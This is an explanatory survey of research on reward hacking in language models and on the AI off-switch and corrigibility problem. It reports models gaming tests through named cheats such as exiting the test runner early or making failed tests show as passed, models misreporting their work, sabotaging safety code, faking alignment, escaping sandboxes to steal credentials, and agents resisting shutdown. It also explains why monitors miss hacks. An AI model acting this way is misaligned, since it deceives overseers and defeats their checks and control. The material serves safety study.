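METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that models that cheated were aware that users didn't want such solutions, and so rejects misunderstanding as the explanation. Later evidence is less clear. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked newer models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which the institute thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding. Whether or not it does, these answers make asking a model if it cheated an unreliable test.

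Rates also vary greatly with the task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, reports that METR found reward hacking by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) in a later evaluation. On *EvilGenie*'s own unambiguous problems, the rate was 0.7%. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such figures into one rate, because they depend on the tasks, the software around the model and the rule for deciding what counts as a hack.

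Low rates are also hard to measure automatically. When METR used GPT-5 to judge other runs, it missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the runs without hacks. In a set of 789 runs that included 18 hacks, a judge with those error rates would flag about 15 hacks and 35 other runs. Most of the flagged runs would not be hacks, so a person would have to check them.

### Anthropic's study of cheating in production training

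In METR's tests, the models misbehaved only within the task. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a study of whether learning to cheat also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. The study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, was written by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, some of them from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

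They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's development that were open to those cheats. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues later used the same three cheats in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). One ends the testing program early with a signal that means success. Another returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The last adds a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passed. Both groups supplied information about the cheats either in the instructions at the start of each task or through extra training on documents written for the purpose.

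The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that scores on all the study's measures of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers want, rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in its own experiments, but no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Those runs also included the training, so learning to cheat probably caused the rise.

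The new behaviours had little to do with passing tests. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists sabotage of safety research, disruption of monitoring, cooperation with hackers and framing of colleagues, among others. When researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. The model also pretended to share its developers' aims. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned that it wanted to break into Anthropic's servers, but told the user that it wanted to help people. It told another user, whose sister had drunk bleach, that this was not much to worry about.

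In one test the model worked as a customer service agent with access to a database. A customer's request contained a hidden offer from a group of hackers, who promised to free the model from its restrictions if it gave them a way in. The model declined, but in its written reasoning it treated the offer as a possible chance to remove its safety constraints and rejected it because the risk of detection was too high. The model would have passed a test based only on its actions.

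Anthropic's researchers then tried to prevent the spread, first with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developed from the method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work, so a designer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

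They also changed the instructions the model received during training. Misalignment was much higher when the instructions strictly forbade reward hacking and the model learned to hack anyway. It fell sharply when the instructions allowed hacking, even though the model continued to hack. Researchers call allowing hacking in this way inoculation prompting, and Anthropic uses it in training Claude as a backstop in case hacks go unnoticed.

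The proposed explanation is that a pretrained model has learned from human writing that cheating goes together with other bad behaviour, so rewarding a forbidden cheat also strengthens deception and sabotage. If the instructions allow the cheat, the model is following them, so the reward should do less to strengthen other bad behaviour. This explanation fits the results for both kinds of instruction, but others may too, and Rogero says it is poorly understood why permission works.

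One objection to the study is that the researchers told the model how to cheat, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to find the hacks itself. Anthropic's earlier released models had learned some hacks in training without becoming broadly misaligned, and the researchers were not sure why. They suggested that those hacks were minor enough to pass as acceptable solutions, unlike the hacks in the study.

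In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary training. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

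This model was misaligned in a narrower way than the one in the 2025 study. It acted badly when a grader was present or misconduct could raise its score, and otherwise appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign of research sabotage or self-preservation. Both experiments showed that rewarded cheating can lead to much more serious actions, but their results differed on whether it also produces goals unrelated to the score.

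Qi and colleagues think reward hacking in training may help explain real security incidents in 2026. In four such cases, which Anthropic reviewed that autumn, its models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection but were misconfigured. Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. It could not trace this biased reasoning to a single cause in training, and the bias did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking could still have contributed to the recklessness, but the review doesn't establish that it did.

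### How cheating passes from one agent to another

Coding agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent's program becomes an example for the next. Hu and colleagues studied whether a cheat can spread this way. They trained four open models on difficult programming problems for 500 steps, using tests vulnerable to the three known cheats. A separate, strict evaluator ran each program in isolation and compared its outputs directly with the right answers. The researchers counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the cheats, passed the original tests and failed the strict evaluator.

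All four models learned to cheat. Two of them then supplied other agents with example programs that had passed the original tests. The examples came from different problems, so an agent couldn't copy an answer. The table shows how often the receiving model wrote a confirmed hack when the examples came from the model that had learned to change the test settings.

| Model that received the examples | With 3 examples | With 10 examples |
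|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The model that supplied the examples was far smaller than some of the models that copied its cheat. Most open models given examples almost never adopted the cheat, perhaps because they couldn't recognise or reproduce it. That can't explain the result for GPT-5.5, which is a strong programmer. The other cheat, ending the testing program early, spread less. Hu and colleagues think this is because the first cheat's settings file looks like an ordinary part of a project, while a bare command to exit has no obvious connection with the task.

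They also worked out when a cheat will keep spreading after the agent that started it has gone. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it, and a small share x of those programs cheat. The chance that exactly one of the k is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent then cheats too, and u the chance that it passes honestly when none of its examples cheat. The share of cheats among its own passing programs is about

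(kθ / u) × x

Cheating therefore grows when kθ is larger than u. With five examples and θ = 0.05, kθ is 0.25. On problems that the agent solves 80% of the time, each step multiplies the share of cheats by about 0.31, so cheating dies out. On problems it solves 20% of the time, the factor is 1.25, so cheating spreads. Similarly, in the experiments, honest programs generally diluted the cheats on the full set of problems, but on hard problems cheating persisted in several chains of agents and increased in one.

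In these systems a coordinating agent often decides which worker gets the next task. Hu and colleagues found that coordinators could come to favour agents that cheat, even when the coordinators did not cheat themselves. If the coordinator sees only test results, the agents that cheat look like the best programmers. Having either the coder or a separate agent review the code reduced the number of hacks in the finished work, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

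### How often models cheat in 2026

METR still found a lot of cheating on some tasks in 2026. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. Rogero also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up on its Time Horizon programming tasks. METR did not consider Sol's results on those tasks a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

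UK AISI measured cheating in its security tests, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text without leaving the permitted area. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. At that sample size, the differences between the three GPT models could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that the institute attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models, not only to raw ability.

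It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Of three studies Rogero cites, two mostly found that cheating increases with capability, each with one family of models as an exception, and the third found that it decreases. The question is hard to settle partly because the amount of cheating depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. Some models that don't cheat on a standard task do cheat on a harder version. This fits the eight-attempt example, where no honest solution competed with the cheat.

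Methods of cheating have become more elaborate, as Rogero's cases from 2026 show. Cursor had a language model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, Claude had found a known solution instead of working one out. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to get the answers to a test. For more than two months before that, models in training had exploited an internal OpenAI system to pass messages to one another. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It closed the gaps and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system.

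Agents also cheat in ordinary work. Rogero cites an analysis in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched real programming sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

Anthropic changed its pre-release testing after the four security incidents, because its earlier audits had not warned of misconduct that severe. The new tests include a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that has no solution inside the permitted area. In a simulated exercise of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside simulations, and still finds it hard to identify the most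 worrying behaviour before release.

### A review of the evidence for loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* because it was unclear how much these experiments prove. They asked whether developers could lose the ability to predict or steer an AI system that seeks power, and examined eight properties that might contribute to this, including reward hacking, strategic deception and self-preservation.

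Three of the researchers independently graded each study on whether it measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The majority view counted. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall and gave reward hacking the same grade. The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean loss of control is unlikely.

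Uuk and colleagues mainly criticise the experiments for being artificial. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. In some studies of deception, a model might have been imitating a familiar pattern under unusual instructions instead of pursuing a goal. The evidence on reward hacking came from two studies in which hacking was rare, and neither confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that their own selection of studies favours striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

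The review is itself limited to systems released up to mid-2025, and it acknowledges that evidence of this kind tends to lag behind the newest models. Later work answers part of the criticism about reward hacking. Wong and colleagues observed reward hacking in training without telling the model how to cheat or rewarding cheats more than correct answers, and Rogero's collected cases include real programming sessions. The evidence of wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's 2025 study still comes mainly from experiments that its researchers designed to produce cheating.

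Better experiments may not be possible for the most dangerous behaviours. For instance, a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself and escape would risk letting it do so. Uuk and colleagues therefore recommend independent evaluators, reporting of incidents after release, and more realistic tests where these are safe.

### Changing the tests

The most direct remedy is to make the cheat fail. Hu and colleagues built a strict evaluator that blocks all three of their cheats. It runs the solution outside the testing program, so stopping early produces no answer and a changed settings file has no effect. It compares outputs as text, so an object defined as equal to everything can't pass.

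But some programs passed the strict evaluator because they contained the expected answers to the test cases. New inputs would catch those programs, though someone has to supply the right outputs. Blocking one way of cheating can also lead a model to look for others. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried to get around the block with different commands, according to Rogero. Better tests reduce cheating, but checking long programs thoroughly may become harder than writing them.

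### Changing the reward

If the tests have to stay imperfect, a developer can add a monitor, a separate detector that flags cheating during training. The developer can then either lower the reward for flagged answers (a penalty) or drop them from the group (screening). *Steering RL Training* found that penalties reduced cheating more than screening did. The eight-attempt example suggests why. If screening removes the cheat, the other seven answers all have a reward of 0, so training on them doesn't change the model. If a penalty lowers the cheat's reward to −1, its advantage becomes −2.65, and training makes it less likely. Penalties also do more damage when the monitor flags an honest solution by mistake, because they push the model away from it.

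Wong and colleagues tested monitors on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In their programming environment, an answer gets a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, and a model can cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. Most training runs with ordinary monitors still ended in cheating. Artificial monitors that made random errors did as well as the ordinary ones or better, even when they were less accurate. Some models had learned during training to cheat in ways that the ordinary monitors missed.

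For a monitor with random errors, simple arithmetic helps explain what a model will learn. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures fit a penalty of 3 points. A cheat then earns 3.5 − 3q, where q is the monitor's accuracy. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q). Honesty pays better when

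q > 1 − s/2

The monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time if the model solves 35% of the problems, but only more than 60% of the time if the model solves 80%. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that including easier problems in training reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. They used what they had learned to design better monitors for medical advice and for writing biographies. In some cases, these monitors reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

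A penalty that is too small can have almost no effect. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a case in which a cheat still earned an average reward of 0.56 after the penalty, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. If one answer in a group of eight cheats and earns 0.56 while the other seven fail and earn −0.08, the cheat's advantage is +2.65, the same as without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the rewards. With a heavier penalty, cheating fell to about 1% under both detectors compared.

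### Changing the instructions

Telling a trained model not to cheat is easy, but METR's results suggest it has little effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a larger experiment, also found a small effect. It planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. In half the runs, the prompt warned against strategies that would not work on new data. The warning reduced hacking, but only by 6.2 percentage points.

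Instructions during training have more effect, though not always the intended one. Hu and colleagues found that forbidding the cheats delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. Permission to cheat is meant instead to reduce other misbehaviour, and in Anthropic's study it did so, though the models still cheated. *Shallow Beliefs* confirms this reduction, as models with permission to cheat scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. *Steering RL Training* tested whether permission also keeps models from learning to cheat, and found modest protection that varied greatly between runs.

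Choosing the wording is largely trial and error. In an October 2025 study of the method, Anthropic reported that prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly tend to protect against it better, but the relationship is noisy. In some cases the protection weakened as training went on. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can confine the misbehaviour to particular contexts without removing it, so a model may pass its tests and still misbehave when part of a prompt resembles its training.

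### Changing the training data

The remaining option is to change the environments in which the model is trained. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to find and remove those that reward misconduct, but it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

Developers can also add training material that teaches better behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misconduct to about zero in one set of fictional dilemmas. Documents about how Claude should act and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The experiments concerned behaviour such as blackmail, so they don't show that the same material would stop a model from cheating on coding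 tests.

Training a model on documents doesn't always work as well as giving it instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on texts that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when researchers questioned the model, argued against the belief or showed it its own hacks. But the belief did not protect the model against wider misalignment once it learned to cheat, whereas a prompt that permitted the hack did.

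## The off switch: agents that can be interrupted

If training goes wrong, people can still switch the agent off, unless it has learned to prevent that. A story about a military drone made this problem widely known in 2023. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that attacked its own operator. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's report of the event by Robinson and Bridgewater, quotes his account.

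The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. It earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it to hold fire. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

No such simulation took place. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), the Society added a correction on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story therefore illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how trained agents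 behave.

DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) quotes Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI who was sceptical of the drone story from the start. He said that reinforcement learning agents tend to misbehave because they take directions literally or exploit the reward, and rarely because they gain some higher understanding and turn on their controllers. His example was a Tetris-playing agent that paused the game before the last brick fell so that it never lost.

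The drone wouldn't need any higher understanding, though. Suppose each site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. A drone that obeys earns 70 points and a drone that silences the operator earns 100, so training would favour silencing the operator if the drone ever tried it. A penalty of more than 30 points for killing the operator would remove that advantage, but destroying the tower would still earn the extra 30.

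Killing the operator helps the drone only if it is allowed to fire when no order arrives. If every attack required explicit permission, the drone could earn no more points once the operator was dead. Requiring permission is therefore a better safeguard than penalising each way of blocking orders in turn, although the drone could still gain by misleading the operator into giving permission.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

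The drone's reward was faulty, because it gave points for attacks that the operator had forbidden. But an agent can learn to avoid interruptions even when its reward is correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from these trips will stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is an unsafe remedy, because it is also likely to bias what the robot learns.

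Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When a person with a remote control or an automatic system that detects danger sends a signal, a separate rule called the interruption policy takes over and selects the robot's actions. In the rain, this rule makes the robot choose "stop" instead of "carry". The training data then show a reward of 0 for trips on which it stopped and 1 for trips on which it carried a box, so its estimate for carrying stays at 1.

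The learning method must also not count the forced stop against the decision to go out. Q-learning meets this requirement, but a similar method called Sarsa doesn't. Where the Q-learning update uses the highest entry for the new state, Sarsa, which stands for "state, action, reward, state, action", uses the entry for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

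Once the robot is outside, its table has an entry of 1 for carrying and 0 for stopping. Leaving discounting aside, Q-learning uses the higher entry, so it values going out at 1 however often the robot has to stop. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so it values going out at 0.5. The reward for sorting is 0.6, so the Sarsa robot stays in and the Q-learning robot goes out. The interruptions don't affect Q-learning's choice because it assumes that the agent will always take the best action next, the same assumption that led it along the edge of the cliff.

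Q-learning alone would not be enough. If someone simply cut the power while the robot was carrying a box, and the result of carrying was recorded as 0, the entry for carrying would fall to about 0.5. The Q-learning robot would then stay indoors too.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When an interruption forces an action on the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead. Outside the warehouse, that action is nearly always "carry", so the value of going out returns to 1.

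They call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it comes to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa have this property, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. It couldn't do so if the button always worked, so in their model the button sometimes fails, and the probability θ that it works rises towards 1. One schedule the proof allows is

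θ = 1 − c/√n

where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start, but the agent then explores less in the states where people interrupt it. An emergency stop that sometimes fails by design would be hard to accept on a dangerous machine. The problem arises only while the agent is learning, since interruptions can't change a frozen policy.

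The proof also requires that the environment have a finite number of states and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible damage. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the states must not include the agent itself or the shutdown signal. The proof doesn't cover methods that adjust the policy directly, such as those that train language models. However, Orseau and Armstrong prove a somewhat weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

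An agent that ignores interruptions can also earn less reward. The robot that keeps going out earns an average of 0.5 per trip, when it could have earned 0.6 indoors. If rain is always part of the job, a designer might prefer a robot that takes it into account. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the related case of an agent that someone stops at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption were coming.

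Newspapers described this research as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the work to several agents learning together, calls that description misleading. Installing a kill switch is technically easy, but it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

### The off-switch game

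A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn to resist its off switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot would have a reason to keep its off switch working. As in their later work on inverse reward design, the robot tries to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is.

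In the game, the robot is considering an action that is worth u to the human. The human knows u, which may be negative, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act without consulting the human, which yields u. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to press the off switch. A rational human allows the action if u is positive and presses the switch if u is negative, so deferring yields the larger of u and 0.

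For every possible u, this is at least as much as acting (u) and at least as much as switching off (0). The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(u,0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the highest value the robot can expect without the human. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

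Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Deferring is worth 8, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. For a robot that is certain the action is worth +10, deferring is worth 10(1 − e). If the human ever errs, this is less than 10, so the robot has a reason to disable its off switch. The drone in Hamilton's story was in this position because, under its scoring system, the value of destroying a missile site was certain.

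A fixed error rate is a crude model, since people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead set the probability that the human allows the action to 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time but allows the harmful one less than 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 7.0.

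They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

σ² × S − |μ| × P(override)

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as u increases, and P(override) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the human's choice. It is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices depend closely on u. The second term is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch.

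Under the theory, a robot shouldn't always defer. In one of the paper's examples, an autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and a toddler can't judge whether it is driving well. But the same calculation could lead a robot to bypass a competent adult if it overestimated how often adults make mistakes. In the numerical example, a robot that put e at 0.4 when it was really 0.1 would expect only 3.2 from deferring. It would therefore act at once and get 4, although deferring was really worth 6.8.

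Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that has no information about what people want has no basis for choosing which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### Wrong beliefs and missing information

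The guarantee in the off-switch game holds only if the robot's beliefs are reasonable. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objected that a programming error in those beliefs could remove the incentive to obey. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 10 and a harmful one −20, and that the human errs 10% of the time. The true probability of harm is 0.2, but the robot believes it is 0.02. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 8.78. It therefore acts, although deferring is really worth 6.8 and acting only 4. With these beliefs, the robot would defer only to a human who erred less than 4% of the time.

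A robot with accurate beliefs seldom needs correction. People need the off switch most when the robot is confidently wrong, but in this game such a robot treats the human's attempt to stop it as a probable mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such errors to future work. They also pointed out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. If a robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

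*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot acting optimally on a human's behalf may sometimes avoid shutdown if it has information the human lacks, even when its beliefs are accurate and the human is rational. Suppose a warning light comes on, the human presses the off switch whenever it is lit, and only the robot can tell that the light is faulty. If deferring is worth 0 and acting is worth 10, a helpful robot acts. The human, however, cannot tell it apart from a robot that is wrong about the light.

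In the model, letting the human and the robot communicate never makes the expected result worse. But when they can exchange only a limited amount of information, the robot may defer less often than it would without any communication. A designer who wants people to keep control therefore can't measure success by results alone.

The human in the game also has one clear set of preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who can't say which of two outcomes is better, perhaps because they have several aims. It also criticises an earlier model in which an irrational human picks the worst option. The fixed error rate e has the same weakness, because tired or hurried people don't reliably pick the wrong answer.

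### What corrigibility requires

Allowing shutdown is only one part of corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015, and Thorstad (2026) summarises their conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. The warehouse robot would meet the repair condition only by accident, since it earns no reward for mending a broken stop button.

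Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by changing its utility function, the numbers it uses to rank outcomes. They built on Armstrong's earlier proposal to compensate an agent for being interrupted. If an agent expects a utility of 10 from continuing and 2 from shutdown, adding 8 to the utility of shutdown makes the two equal. If only 7 were added, the agent would still prefer to continue, and if 9 were added, it would try to get people to shut it down. Even when the amount is exactly right, the agent has no reason to protect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this indifference as the best result that Soares's approach achieved.

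*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit. No single reward function can satisfy all five of the paper's corrigibility criteria across environments where an agent can shut down or tamper with its reward. In these environments, shutting down earns 0 from then on, and tampering makes every later reward more than twice the highest ordinary one. If the highest ordinary reward is 1, the tampered reward is 2.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, tampering is worth about 19 and not tampering is worth at most 10. An agent that only maximises its return will therefore tamper. The result does not rule out designs that keep several objectives separate and rank safety above the task.

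*Corrigibility Transformation* instead starts with an ordinary goal and converts it into one that leads the agent to accept correction. The resulting agent is meant to shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its original goal. An extension covers any agents it creates, since it could otherwise use them to get around the restrictions. Unlike safe interruptibility, the method applies to an agent whose model of the world includes the agent itself.

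### Theorems about shutdown and replies to them

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to show how hard it is to build a competent agent that leaves its off switch alone. Thorstad explains Thornley's first theorem with an example. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 2. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the chance of a press is 50% and its expected value is 6. Lowering the chance to 10% gives 9.2, and raising it to 90% gives 2.8. The agent therefore tries to prevent presses. If it preferred shutdown, it would try to make a press more likely. It has no reason to do either only if it has no preference between continuing and shutting down.

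The theorem rests on six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory. For example, the agent's preferences are transitive, and it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The most contested assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad's main reply is that the theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. Suppose it convinces the agent that continuing has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of one worth −100. Continuing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the agent prefers shutdown. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to tampering after such a request, which contradicts the contested assumption. Thorstad compares the agent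 to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

Both replies depend on what the agent has learned. The first assumes that the agent treats the request as good evidence, which Carey's confidently wrong robot doesn't do. The second works only if training has taught the agent to respect requests even in new situations. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent not to tamper with its button. Thorstad thinks such special training is needed only if the agent would otherwise be inclined to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, and that nobody has shown it would be.

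Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave an argument in 2023 for expecting that inclination. They assume that training leaves an agent equally likely to have any reward function that fits its training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well. This new function favours continuing if the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards. If nine such states are available, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so at most one in ten favours shutdown.

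Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained networks apply what they have learned to similar cases. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. This is a strong objection to the calculation, but it doesn't establish that an agent will learn the right lesson about shutdown. The coin-game agent applied its training very well to new levels, but it had learned the wrong lesson, which was to go right.

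Thorstad's conclusion is also limited to whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, and Thorstad accepts that future models probably will in some situations too. An agent that resisted shutdown while damaging a company's database would be a serious problem even if humanity was never at risk.

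### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes removing the preference his theorem depends on. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer to do more useful work in ten steps rather than less, but it wouldn't give anything up to get ten steps instead of five. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents this way, using a reward called DReST, which is lower when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length.

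Suppose an agent in a maze can let the run end after two steps or press a button that extends it to five. Collecting as many coins as possible earns 1 at either length, and each repetition of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. After one short run, another short run earns at most 0.9, while a long run still earns 1. The agent does best by choosing both lengths about equally often and collecting coins efficiently in each. The researchers measure this balance with

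neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

which is 1 if the agent chooses two lengths equally often, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The simple agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models. On a test set, the DReST agents scored 11% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents with one training algorithm and 18% higher with another. But this measure compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so choosing a short run doesn't lower its score.

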